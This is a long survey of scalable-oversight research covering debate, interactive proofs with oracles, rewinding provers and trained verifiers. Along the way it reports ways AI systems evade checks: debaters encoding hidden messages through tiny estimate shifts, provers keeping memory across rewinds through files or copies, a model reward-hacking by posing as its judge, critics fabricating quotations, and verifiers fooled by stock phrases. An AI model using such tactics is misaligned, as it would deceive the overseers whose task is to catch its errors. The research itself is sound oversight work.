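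Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a theory, and so most do. Reversing the majority would take 17 errors among the 66. Each of these papers therefore gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the theory lacks majority support, checking a random paper from the 66 exposes a false answer more than a quarter of the time. If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, one error is enough to reverse the conclusion. Each paper then has a weight of 1, ρ is 50, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

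Over d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least ρ^−d, and an honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, Bob's chance is at least 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 independent debates, each ending with one human judgment, would give a 99% chance of catching the false claim. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking all of them would take about 9.5 billion judgments.

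This guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. Each side's best strategy is also to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

Li and colleagues proved that the number of answers needed cannot be much lower. If the argument has sensitivity ρ at every step and the questions at the end are all different, any method that treats human judgment as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d answers. This bound holds for each such argument separately, so a cleverer protocol couldn't do much better on even some of them without using information about how the human judges. The count includes Bob's predictions of human answers, so the bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the verifier may need only one human answer but Bob has to go through the whole argument.

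If all 1,000 clauses of the contract must be acceptable, ρ is 1,000, and Bob's random draw is no better than an ordinary spot check. Doubly-efficient debate works much better here, because an AI can easily read all the clauses and point to the bad one. The sampling protocol is more useful when the evidence is too extensive for either AI to write out but the conclusion doesn't depend on any single piece of it, as may be true of a large scientific literature.

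### What a winning debater can still hide

A debate may do harm even if it always reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) showed that a debater can win with a correct answer while using the choice of evidence to influence what else the verifier believes. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was the cause, though nobody asked her about the cause. The paper's point is that many different arguments can win, and the rules do not determine which one a debater will use. It does not show that honest debaters lose, though its title might suggest that.

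Holland and colleagues work this out for the version of doubly-efficient debate with probabilities. Alice shifts each estimate up or down, depending on the message she wants to convey. When K is 1, shifts below 1/2,400 hardly affect her chance of winning, because they are too small for an honest Bob to challenge. But the information they carry grows in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift. With shifts of 1/2,400, Alice would need on the order of six million steps to reveal most of a one-bit message.

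A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge the average of Alice's errors over a long run of steps. With K still 1, averaging over 10,000 steps would expose a constant shift of 1/15,000. A debater who shifted every estimate by that much would win at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim would still win at least three in five. But the verifier has to audit many more steps, and the theorem covers only this way of hiding a message.

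### The assumption that somebody argues for the truth

All these protocols need at least one honest side. Irving and colleagues expect honesty to emerge because a debater who exposes a lie wins, without assuming that either AI is honest by nature. Chen and colleagues object that this works only if the incentives are right, the two AIs are equally able, and one of them does end up telling the truth. Two copies of the same model may share a blind spot and both miss an error. Both might also put hiding a flaw ahead of winning, and then neither would point it out to the verifier.

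The theorems do not rule this out, because they describe what an honest debater could achieve, not what training will produce. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which reports experiments with debating models, notes that a safety argument based on debate also needs assumptions about whether training converges and whether the models explore enough strategies.

The opponent has the least to do in the protocol of Li and colleagues. Bob only computes the weights and makes a random draw, so he doesn't need to judge whether Alice is right. When the weights are as easy to compute as they are for a majority vote, an ordinary program could do this, and the verifier would not have to trust a second AI. Chen and colleagues drop the opponent and have the verifier question a single AI, but no such protocol can work for every computation that consults an oracle.

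## Overseeing a stronger AI without assuming an honest one

A verifier questioning a single untrusted AI has to find any wrong step itself, with no opponent to point it out. For some computations, it can do this only by checking nearly everything. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this for computations that consult an oracle.

Suppose a computation asks the oracle 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. Suppose also that the number is odd and that an honest prover can convince the verifier of this. Changing the oracle's answer to one randomly chosen question makes the claim false. A cheating prover that knows which answer changed can run the honest prover's program and feed it the old answer to that question. It will then send exactly the messages that the honest prover would have sent before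 the change. The verifier can notice the difference only by asking the oracle that question. If it asks 100 of the 1,000 questions, it misses the change 90% of the time, and then it is as likely to accept the false claim as it was to accept the true one.

More rounds of interaction do not help, and neither does limiting the prover's computing power, because the cheating prover does hardly more work than the honest one. The number of questions the verifier asks the oracle must therefore grow in proportion to the number the computation asks. However, the proof of this uses an oracle whose answers are random and a computation that depends on every one of them. A protocol with a single prover can still work if the answers are less random or the computation is less sensitive to them.

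### Computations that survive wrong answers

A robust computation is one whose output stays the same when a small fraction of its oracle's answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues gave several protocols for such computations. The fastest uses a hash tree, which lets a prover commit to a long text without sending it:

1. The prover carries out the computation and commits to the full list of questions and answers.
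2. It proves that the computation gives the claimed output if these answers are right. This claim does not involve the oracle, so Kilian's protocol for committed proofs can handle it.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the questions to the oracle. It rejects if any answer differs.

Suppose the output stays correct even if 1% of the answers are wrong. A prover who claims a false output must then have given false answers for more than 1% of the list, so each random check has less than a 99% chance of missing them. It takes 110 checks to bring the chance of missing every false answer down to one third, and about 2,760 to bring it down to 2^−40, less than one in a trillion. The number of checks is the same whether the list has a hundred thousand entries or a billion.

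The verifier needs to know how many wrong answers it would take to change the output. For a simple vote, the verifier can require a clear margin. If a prover claims that 66,000 of 99,000 papers support a theory, but fewer than half do, then at least a sixth of its answers are false, and 26 random checks will find a false one with 99% probability. For a more complicated computation, working out how many errors would change the output may require knowing all the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust to such errors.

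They argue that robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is human judgment, because people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes could reverse would mean little. They also suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. This protects against human mistakes, but much less against a dishonest prover, which can put all its lies in one place.

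Suppose nine lawyers judge each of the 1,000 clauses in a contract, and every clause must be acceptable. To hide a clause that all nine would reject, the prover has to falsify only five of the 9,000 answers. The verifier would need nearly 2,000 random checks to cut the chance of missing all five to one third, about twice the 1,000 needed to ask one lawyer about every clause. Chen and colleagues' leading example is a contract in which every passage must be correct, and such a task is not robust. They list the general question of how redundancy could produce robustness as an open problem.

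### When questions depend on earlier answers

Chen and colleagues also have a version without cryptography, which is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. It has no hash tree, so the prover reveals entries of the list only after learning which ones the verifier requests. This is safe if the input alone determines all the questions. An ordinary interactive proof can then show that the prover has stated the right questions, and the oracle supplies the right answers, so the prover has no freedom to alter the entries.

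Questions are adaptive if they depend on earlier answers. For example, a verifier reviewing a contract might ask about exceptions to a liability limit only if the prover has already answered that the contract contains such a limit. A few false early answers, too few for random checks to find, can change many later questions. Different sets of false early answers lead to different lists of later questions, and the prover could choose among them once it knew where the verifier would check.

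To prevent this, the prover first sends a checksum for each level of questions, where a level depends only on answers from earlier levels. The checksum is a short summary that differs between any two different lists that are both within the permitted number of errors of the same correct list. If one error is permitted, two numbers are enough: the sum of the entries, and the sum of each entry times its position. Two such lists differ in at most two places. If their first sums agree, the two differences cancel, but they no longer cancel when multiplied by different positions. So at most one list within the permitted number of errors can match the checksum, and the prover has committed to it before seeing any of the verifier's choices.

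In general, the checksum needs two numbers for every permitted error. With a million questions and a tolerance of 1%, each level needs about 20,000 numbers, even if each entry fits into a single number. The verifier can choose a lower tolerance to shorten the checksums, but it must then ask the oracle more questions. Whatever tolerance it chooses, its total work grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of questions.

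### Polynomial oracles and signed answers

If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree over a finite field, the computation does not have to be robust. Chen and colleagues have the prover commit to two polynomials, G for the computation's questions to the oracle and F for the answers, so that G(i) is the i-th question and F(i) is its answer. The prover shows that the computation gives the claimed output with these questions and answers. The verifier then draws a random number u, asks the prover for G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle question G(u). If F is correct, the oracle's answer is F(u).

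One question to the oracle is enough because a single false answer makes F a different polynomial from the correct one, and two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, they agree at no more than about 10^8 points. In a field with 2^128 elements, the verifier draws one of these points with probability below 10^−30. The protocol also relies on the assumption that a certain lattice problem is hard.

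However, G(u) is usually not a real question. Someone with a database can still answer it by extending the database to a polynomial, but a lawyer cannot. Chen and colleagues present this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, let the oracle attach a digital signature to every answer. For example, a company might claim that a secret molecule has passed a series of laboratory tests. A business partner cannot repeat the tests without a sample, which would reveal the structure. If the laboratory signs its results, the company can prove in zero knowledge that it holds signed results supporting the claim. Chiesa and colleagues showed that this works for every computation with an oracle, assuming only that hash collisions are hard to find. They also proved that without signatures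 or some other assumption, zero knowledge is impossible in general, even if the verifier may do more work than the computation itself requires.

Signatures remove the need for robustness and for an honest opponent, but the verifier has to trust whoever signs. They also save no human work, because the oracle still has to answer every question in the computation and sign each answer. That may be acceptable when the oracle is a database or an automated test, but it would defeat the purpose if the oracle were a lawyer who had to read all 1,000 clauses.

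### Rewinding the prover

Someone who runs an AI model on their own machine can save its state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues use this to make the prover stick to one text without hash trees or checksums. They call their protocol a rewindable interactive proof. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The prover computes a long encoding of all the oracle's answers and all the intermediate results of the computation. It does not send the encoding, and the verifier saves the prover's state.
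2. To read one place in the encoding, the verifier asks for that place alone. It restores the saved state before every further request.
3. From a few such readings, the verifier checks that the answers in the encoding lead to the claimed output.
4. It picks some of the oracle questions at random, recovers the recorded answers in the same way, and puts the questions to the oracle itself.

A restored prover has no memory of the other requests, so its reply depends only on the saved state and the current request. All its possible replies therefore amount to a fixed text, as if it had written the text down and handed it over. The full protocol has several rounds, each with its own text and saved state. It uses no cryptography and is sound against provers with unlimited computing power.

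The theorem covers circuits of logic gates in which some gates consult the oracle. Suppose the circuit has S gates, n input bits and m output bits, and its output does not change when a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The verifier reads the circuit once and can then check any number of inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, each check takes time proportional to n + m + 1/ε, however large S is, and the number of oracle queries is proportional to 1/ε. The honest prover's time grows only linearly with S. In Chen and colleagues' version without cryptography, the verifier's work increases with the number of oracle questions and the depth of the circuit.

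One run has a soundness error of at most 1/3. For ε = 1%, each run takes 180 oracle queries rather than 110, because this bound also has to cover the other steps of the protocol. Repeating the run 26 times brings the error below 2^−40 and takes 4,680 queries.

### The MNIST experiment and the comparison with Flock

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses the digit from only six bright pixels of an image. It was right 59.4% of the time on random sets of six pixels. The circuit queried the oracle on many such sets from one image and output whether a majority of the guesses were a given digit.

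They used 50 images and increased the number of views from 2^8 to 2^26, keeping the soundness error at 2^−40 in a single run. The table gives medians:

| Views in the circuit | Verifier's oracle queries | Time to evaluate the circuit directly | Verifier's time, relative to direct evaluation | Prover's time, relative to direct evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
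| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 67 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The number of queries hardly changes because the circuits were about equally robust at every size. Their outputs typically tolerated about 31% wrong answers, and at that level 77 random checks are enough. The verifier saved time only above about seven million views, but this comparison understates the protocol's benefit because the classifier's answers came from a table computed in advance, so consulting the oracle took almost no time. If each answer came from a person or a large model, the saving in queries would matter much more than the verifier's own arithmetic.

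The experiment provides little evidence about whether real oversight tasks are suitable, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. They chose images for which the vote was not close, and they drew the views at random instead of letting an adversary pick them. The verifier did not need a prover for this task, because it could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the oracle's answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and these circuits did neither.

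The second experiment replaced the hash tree in Flock, the proof system for hash computations, with rewinding. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. At the largest size, it took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8. The prover was faster partly because it no longer had to hash the encoding and could compute some parts of it only when the verifier queried them. Some of the speedup also came from using a lower security target, which is sufficient when a verifier is present. The computation did not consult an oracle. Both experiments used a conventional program as the prover, so they do not show how well rewinding works with a language model.

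### What the saved state has to include

Rewinding works only if it erases everything the prover has learned since the verifier saved the state. Guan and colleagues warn that soundness fails if a cheating prover can use storage that the verifier does not rewind. An AI agent that can write to a file, edit a web page or message another copy of itself could keep a record of the earlier requests. The verifier would have to restore the agent's tools along with the model and cut off the agent's access to everything else.

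The oracle could also pass information across the rewind. The theorem assumes that the oracle is a fixed function, so its answers never depend on earlier questions. But a person who answers questions from both the prover and the verifier remembers them, and a prover could phrase its questions so that the person's later answers reveal something about what happened before the rewind.

The verifier must also control the machine that runs the model. A company can restore its own model to an earlier state, but a customer who reaches the model over the internet cannot confirm that the company has done so. Guan and colleagues suggest trusted hardware or a virtual machine for such cases. They do not count the work of saving and restoring, although each restore of a real model means copying its state, and the protocol restores the prover before every request.

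### Writing the task as a computation

The verifier in all these protocols has a complete description of the computation and lacks only the time to carry it out. "Put each clause to a lawyer and report whether all are acceptable" can be written as a circuit with an oracle. Nobody knows how to do that for "find out whether this research plan is sound" without leaving most of the work to a single oracle question, and the theorem on rewinding requires the questions to be short. Chen and colleagues name tasks that people do not know how to perform as an open problem, and overseers most need help with those tasks.

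As in doubly-efficient debate, the honest prover must also carry out the whole computation, however long, and predict people's answers. If it mispredicts 1% of them, the 2,760 checks that catch a cheat will almost certainly reject the honest AI too. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, provided that the computation tolerates many more errors than the AI makes. For example, if the output is still correct when 10% of the answers are wrong, and the AI mispredicts 1%, the verifier could make 300 checks and reject if it finds more than 12 mismatches. The chance of rejecting an honest AI and the chance of missing a list with more than 10% false answers would each be below one in 10,000.

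### Errors that people share

Robustness handles occasional slips well, but some errors are hard for everyone to avoid, like the one in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. If each of nine reviewers independently has a 60% chance of making such an error, the majority will be wrong 73% of the time, so asking more people makes the result worse.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) models a person as an oracle whose answers vary at random. The overseer can handle this variation by repeating each question enough times. Irving handles systematic errors separately, by requiring a computation designed to be safe even though people answer some questions wrongly. An interactive proof can only show that the AI carried out that computation faithfully.

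An error on one question can also spread to many others. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a theory, but 40 of those 66 rely on the same faulty measurement and reviewers do not recognize the fault. The majority survives 16 wrong verdicts, but this one misunderstanding produces 40. An honest AI would report the reviewers' verdicts correctly, every random check would pass, and the conclusion could still be wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect errors of this kind when AI systems do safety research, because many of its tasks lack clear criteria and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. They add that existing oversight protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

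An AI that learns from human approval has an incentive to produce work whose faults people tend to miss. This is less of a risk while overseers know things the AI does not. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight protocols help human evaluators. They found that the good results probably came partly from knowledge that the evaluators had and the models lacked, and that this advantage shrinks as models become more capable.

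## Training and testing AI provers and verifiers

The theorems about debate and rewinding assume a verifier that follows fixed rules. To check an AI model's work, developers often use another model as the verifier. Nobody has proved an error bound for such a model, so developers can only measure how often it accepts false claims. The warrant is then nearly all inductive, whereas with a proven bound, induction is needed only to trust the coins, the machine and, in debate, the human answers.

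### Proved and measured soundness

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a typical test on graduate-level science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the correct answer but told to defend a wrong one for up to 12 rounds against a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which acted as the verifier. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs (9.1%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

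The 9.1% figure is an average over one set of questions, with one prover that was told to deceive but had no practice. It is therefore not a soundness error, which describes the worst case. Even for this setup, with only 198 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 14%. A prover trained against Haiku might succeed much more often, and the experiment sets no upper limit on its success rate.

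Testing also cannot establish error rates as low as those that theorems guarantee. If a verifier rejects all 300 false claims in a test, one can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of claims like them. Showing in the same way that the rate is below 2^−40 would require more than three trillion false claims without a mistake. Freivalds' test reaches that rate in forty rounds because each round uses new, independent random choices. Asking a model forty times does not give the same guarantee, because its mistakes have common causes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated verifiers, cites an estimate that nine leading AI judges together are worth only about two independent votes.

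Some guarantees for learned verifiers lie between deduction and induction. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies when a verifier can learn from examples to reject every false chain of reasoning on most problems. The guarantee is a theorem, but it assumes that future problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. An adversary who picks the problem could look for one on which the verifier accepts a false chain.

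### Training a model to satisfy a fixed verifier

In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed training only the prover. A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves it to a fixed verifier whose soundness is a theorem. They tested this on greatest common divisors. Given 212 and 159, the model should answer 53 and supply the coefficients 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Every common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides this combination, so none can be larger than 53, and the check rejects any wrong answer however the model was trained.

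The model can learn by imitating records of conversations that the verifier accepted, or by generating its own attempts and learning from the ones that pass. A small language model trained by imitation gave the right divisor almost every time but could prove only about 60% of its answers. When the records also included the intermediate steps of the calculation, it could prove about 96%. These are measured rates, and the rate could be much lower for unusual inputs. Failing to get correct answers accepted on those inputs would reduce completeness but not soundness.

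AI systems that write proofs in Lean have the same advantage. As *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) puts it, "a proof checker cannot be flattered", although it can still contain bugs or check a formal statement that differs from the intended one.

A fixed verifier can also check how good a trained model is. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) considers a client who pays a company to train a classifier, a program that answers yes or no about each case. The client wants to know that the classifier's error rate is at most ε above the lowest that any classifier of a given type could achieve. Proof that the company ran the training program correctly would not establish this, because the company might have used poor data. The paper calls an interactive proof of this error bound "PAC verification", after "probably approximately correct",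 a standard model of learning.

If some classifier of that type makes no errors, the client only has to test the one it bought. About 15,000 random examples are enough to estimate its error rate to within one percentage point with 90% confidence, however complex the type is. Learning a classifier from scratch takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, where ε is the allowed error rate and d, which can be arbitrarily large, measures the complexity of the type.

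Usually, however, nobody knows how well the best classifier would do, so an error rate of 15% could be excellent or terrible. The company then has to prove that no classifier of the same type does much better. Take classifiers that answer "yes" for every number from some threshold upwards and "no" below it. The company names two points a and b, where a is at most b. It claims that 14% of all cases are below a but should get a "yes", and that another 14% are at or above b but should get a "no". To check this, the client only has to estimate the two percentages. A threshold at or above a gets the whole first group wrong, and a threshold at or below b gets the whole second group wrong. Every threshold does at least one of these, so they all have an error rate of at least 14%.

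For a more complicated type of classifier built from many thresholds, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the prover's help reduces the number of examples the client needs to roughly its square root. Ignoring constants, a client who would need a million examples to estimate the best possible error rate alone would need only a thousand with help. The proofs are sound even if the company has unlimited computing power. For some other types of classifier, though, checking takes about as many examples as learning.

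### Training the verifier as well

Most tasks have no fixed verifier with a proven bound on its error. In 2021 Cem Anil and three colleagues proposed prover-verifier games, in which both parties are neural networks. The prover learns to get its claim accepted whether or not it is true, and the verifier learns to give the right verdict. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and optimized the prover's messages directly to fool it, but its verdicts remained reliable. This is much stronger evidence of reliability than a test with a prover that has not been optimized to deceive, though it covers only the attacks that this optimization could find.

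Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models and grade-school mathematics in 2024. They trained three models in turn:

1. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. A helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
3. A deceptive prover earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people with little time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but they judged the deceptive prover's less accurately because it had become better at misleading them. Training only for correct answers had made solutions harder to check.

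Making solutions easier to check can reduce their accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate "translator" to turn its solution into a checkable proof. In the game, a deceptive translator argues for a wrong answer, and it receives the correct one so that it can avoid it. The paper proves that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the honest translator is faithful to the original solution and the verifier is complete and sound. The theorem does not show that any training run reaches this equilibrium.

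In Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day's work on neural interactive proofs, the verifier learns to question one or more provers over several rounds. Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on telling graphs apart and, with language models, on judging whether programs were correct. The graph problem has an interactive proof with a proven bound on the verifier's chance of error, but that bound does not apply to a neural network that learns to ask its own questions.

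### Whether a weaker judge learns from a debate

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates about a long text did not help human judges answer questions about it. In later experiments, judges did better when the debaters could quote from a text that the judges could not see, but the quotations may have helped more than the argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points.

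*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* goes further in explaining when debate works. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, a critic, which was another copy of the strong model, first said whether it agreed. The table gives the change in the judge's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with consultancy. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of correct verdicts:

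| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in F1 (points) | Own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

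The small changes in the second and third rows could be chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. In the other three pairs, the critic was clearly better at this, and it cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later found improvements in mathematics for the same three pairs (*When does debate help a weak judge?*).

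Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest two easy checks to run before relying on debate: whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments with people. Its 507 participants answered questions with two possible answers about little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. After a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, so the nine-point gap at the end may be a fairer measure of the benefit than the change within each group.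 Even after a debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

The effect of debate on AI judges varied widely by model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance. When copies of one model discussed their verdicts, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The reverse was true when the panel was made up of different models.

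*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tested a method in which the two models resolve their differences step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% but lowered two stronger judges' accuracy by about 3%.

### What happens when the prover trains against the judge

These experiments mostly used debaters that had never trained against the judge. An AI that learns from a judge's approval may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured reward hacking on competition mathematics problems. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself.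 The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results.

In the baseline, the model earned a reward when the judge approved its solution. The rewards kept rising, but accuracy eventually began to fall. The model had learned to insert remarks in which it posed as the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

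In the debate version, the model also learned to write critiques, and a critique earned more the less the judge approved of the solution. The judge then remained about as good at telling right from wrong answers, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

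The difference at the peak is small, but accuracy stayed at its peak, which matters more because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

This success depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also tried a weakened judge that could not reason before answering. The critic then made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge.

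A judge can also fail by rejecting correct solutions. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a training run with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, in which the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In one version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in its last turn, when nobody could reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solutions kept improving. Training can therefore produce a useful model while making the verifier worse, so we can't use the model's accuracy to decide whether to trust the judge's verdicts.

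Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, found a similar benefit from critics without any training. They generated up to 20 answers to each of ten programming problems and kept the one the judge preferred. Generating more answers made the selected ones worse when the judge worked alone, but not when it had a critic. Optimizing the critic as well made no significant difference. Ten problems is a very small sample.

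### Learned checkers of mathematical proofs

A fixed program can compare a final answer with an answer key, but it cannot tell whether a proof in ordinary language is valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to grade proofs, using sample proofs that experts had graded 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained another model to write proofs that the verifier grades highly. A verifier rewarded only for giving the right grade can invent errors to justify a low one, so Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported errors exist.

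They retrained the verifier on new proofs so that it could keep up with the improving prover. In the last two rounds, the system labelled these proofs without human graders. It produced many analyses of each proof, used the meta-verifier to check any errors identified, and labelled the proof correct if no error was confirmed. When checked, these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every analysis misses an error, the proof is labelled correct and the next verifier learns to accept that error.

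For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and refines them for up to 16 rounds, until one passes all 64 checks. Experts who read the best proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results are good evidence that the system works on this kind of problem, but a search gives the verifier many more chances to accept a wrong proof than a single attempt does. Each round can produce 512 new proofs, so 16 rounds can produce about 8,200. If all of them were wrong and each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of passing every check, at least one would pass more than half the time.

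Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a much smaller prover using grades from the open model GPT-OSS-20B, which followed a marking scheme for each problem. When a different model, Gemini 3 Pro, graded the results, this training had raised the score on one set of proof problems from 33.3% to 44.9%, but on another only from 39.5% to 40.0%. An experienced evaluator read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting Gemini. The evaluator and Gemini disagreed substantially about one solution, which the evaluator considered wrong because of an algebraic error and too many gaps. Since the model had trained against GPT-OSS-20B, this check is weak evidence on whether it had learned to fool that grader.

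Other evidence suggests that AI verifiers can be easy to fool. *Checking the Checkers* finds that they tend to accept too many solutions, and that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase is enough to make some of them accept wrong answers most of the time. In one experiment it cites, rewording a model's solutions erased over 40% of its gain in reward, so part of the gain came from style.

Developers have tried several ways to make verifiers more reliable. The system in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if eight separate passes all accept it. If a bad proof had an independent 30% chance of passing each time, it would pass all eight about once in 15,000 attempts. If the passes' errors were so correlated that eight passes were worth only two independent ones, it would get through 9% of the time. Using different models as prover and verifier should reduce shared errors. *QED*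 (2026), which describes a system for research problems, reports that a model checking its own proofs accepted more wrong ones, even in a separate session. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead improves the training labels, marking a proof correct only if a Lean version compiles and another model confirms that the two versions match. The resulting verifier reads ordinary language, so its soundness is still measured rather than proved, even though Lean helped to train it.

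### How to judge a trained system

Anyone who has to decide whether to trust such a system can ask what the verifier is, whether its soundness is proved or measured, which provers the evidence covers, and what happens when the prover improves:

| Verifier | Soundness | Provers covered | If the prover improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check of a common divisor | Proved, no error | All | Nothing changes |
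| Client testing a classifier with random examples | Proved, small error | All | Nothing changes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on science questions | Measured, 6–9% of wrong answers accepted | One model told to deceive | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a critic | Measured, stable during training | Models trained against it | Held up, with a word limit on critiques |
| DeepSeekMath-V2's proof checker | Measured by experts on competition problems | Models trained against it | Developers retrain it, partly on its own labels |

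The most informative test of a verifier's soundness is to freeze the verifier, train a new prover to fool it, and have experts or a formal checker examine a random sample of the work the verifier accepts. The sample should come from accepted work because, as with primality tests, the share of accepted claims that are false depends on how many claims were false to begin with, as well as on the verifier's error rates. If nine in ten claims are false, as may happen with very hard problems, a verifier that accepts 9% of false claims and 90% of true ones will be wrong about 47% of the claims it accepts.

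The test also has to be repeated for each stronger prover. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), success rates across four oversight games fell as the overseen systems became stronger relative to their overseers. In debate, one of the four games, judges with greater general ability did better, though the debaters' ability made little difference.
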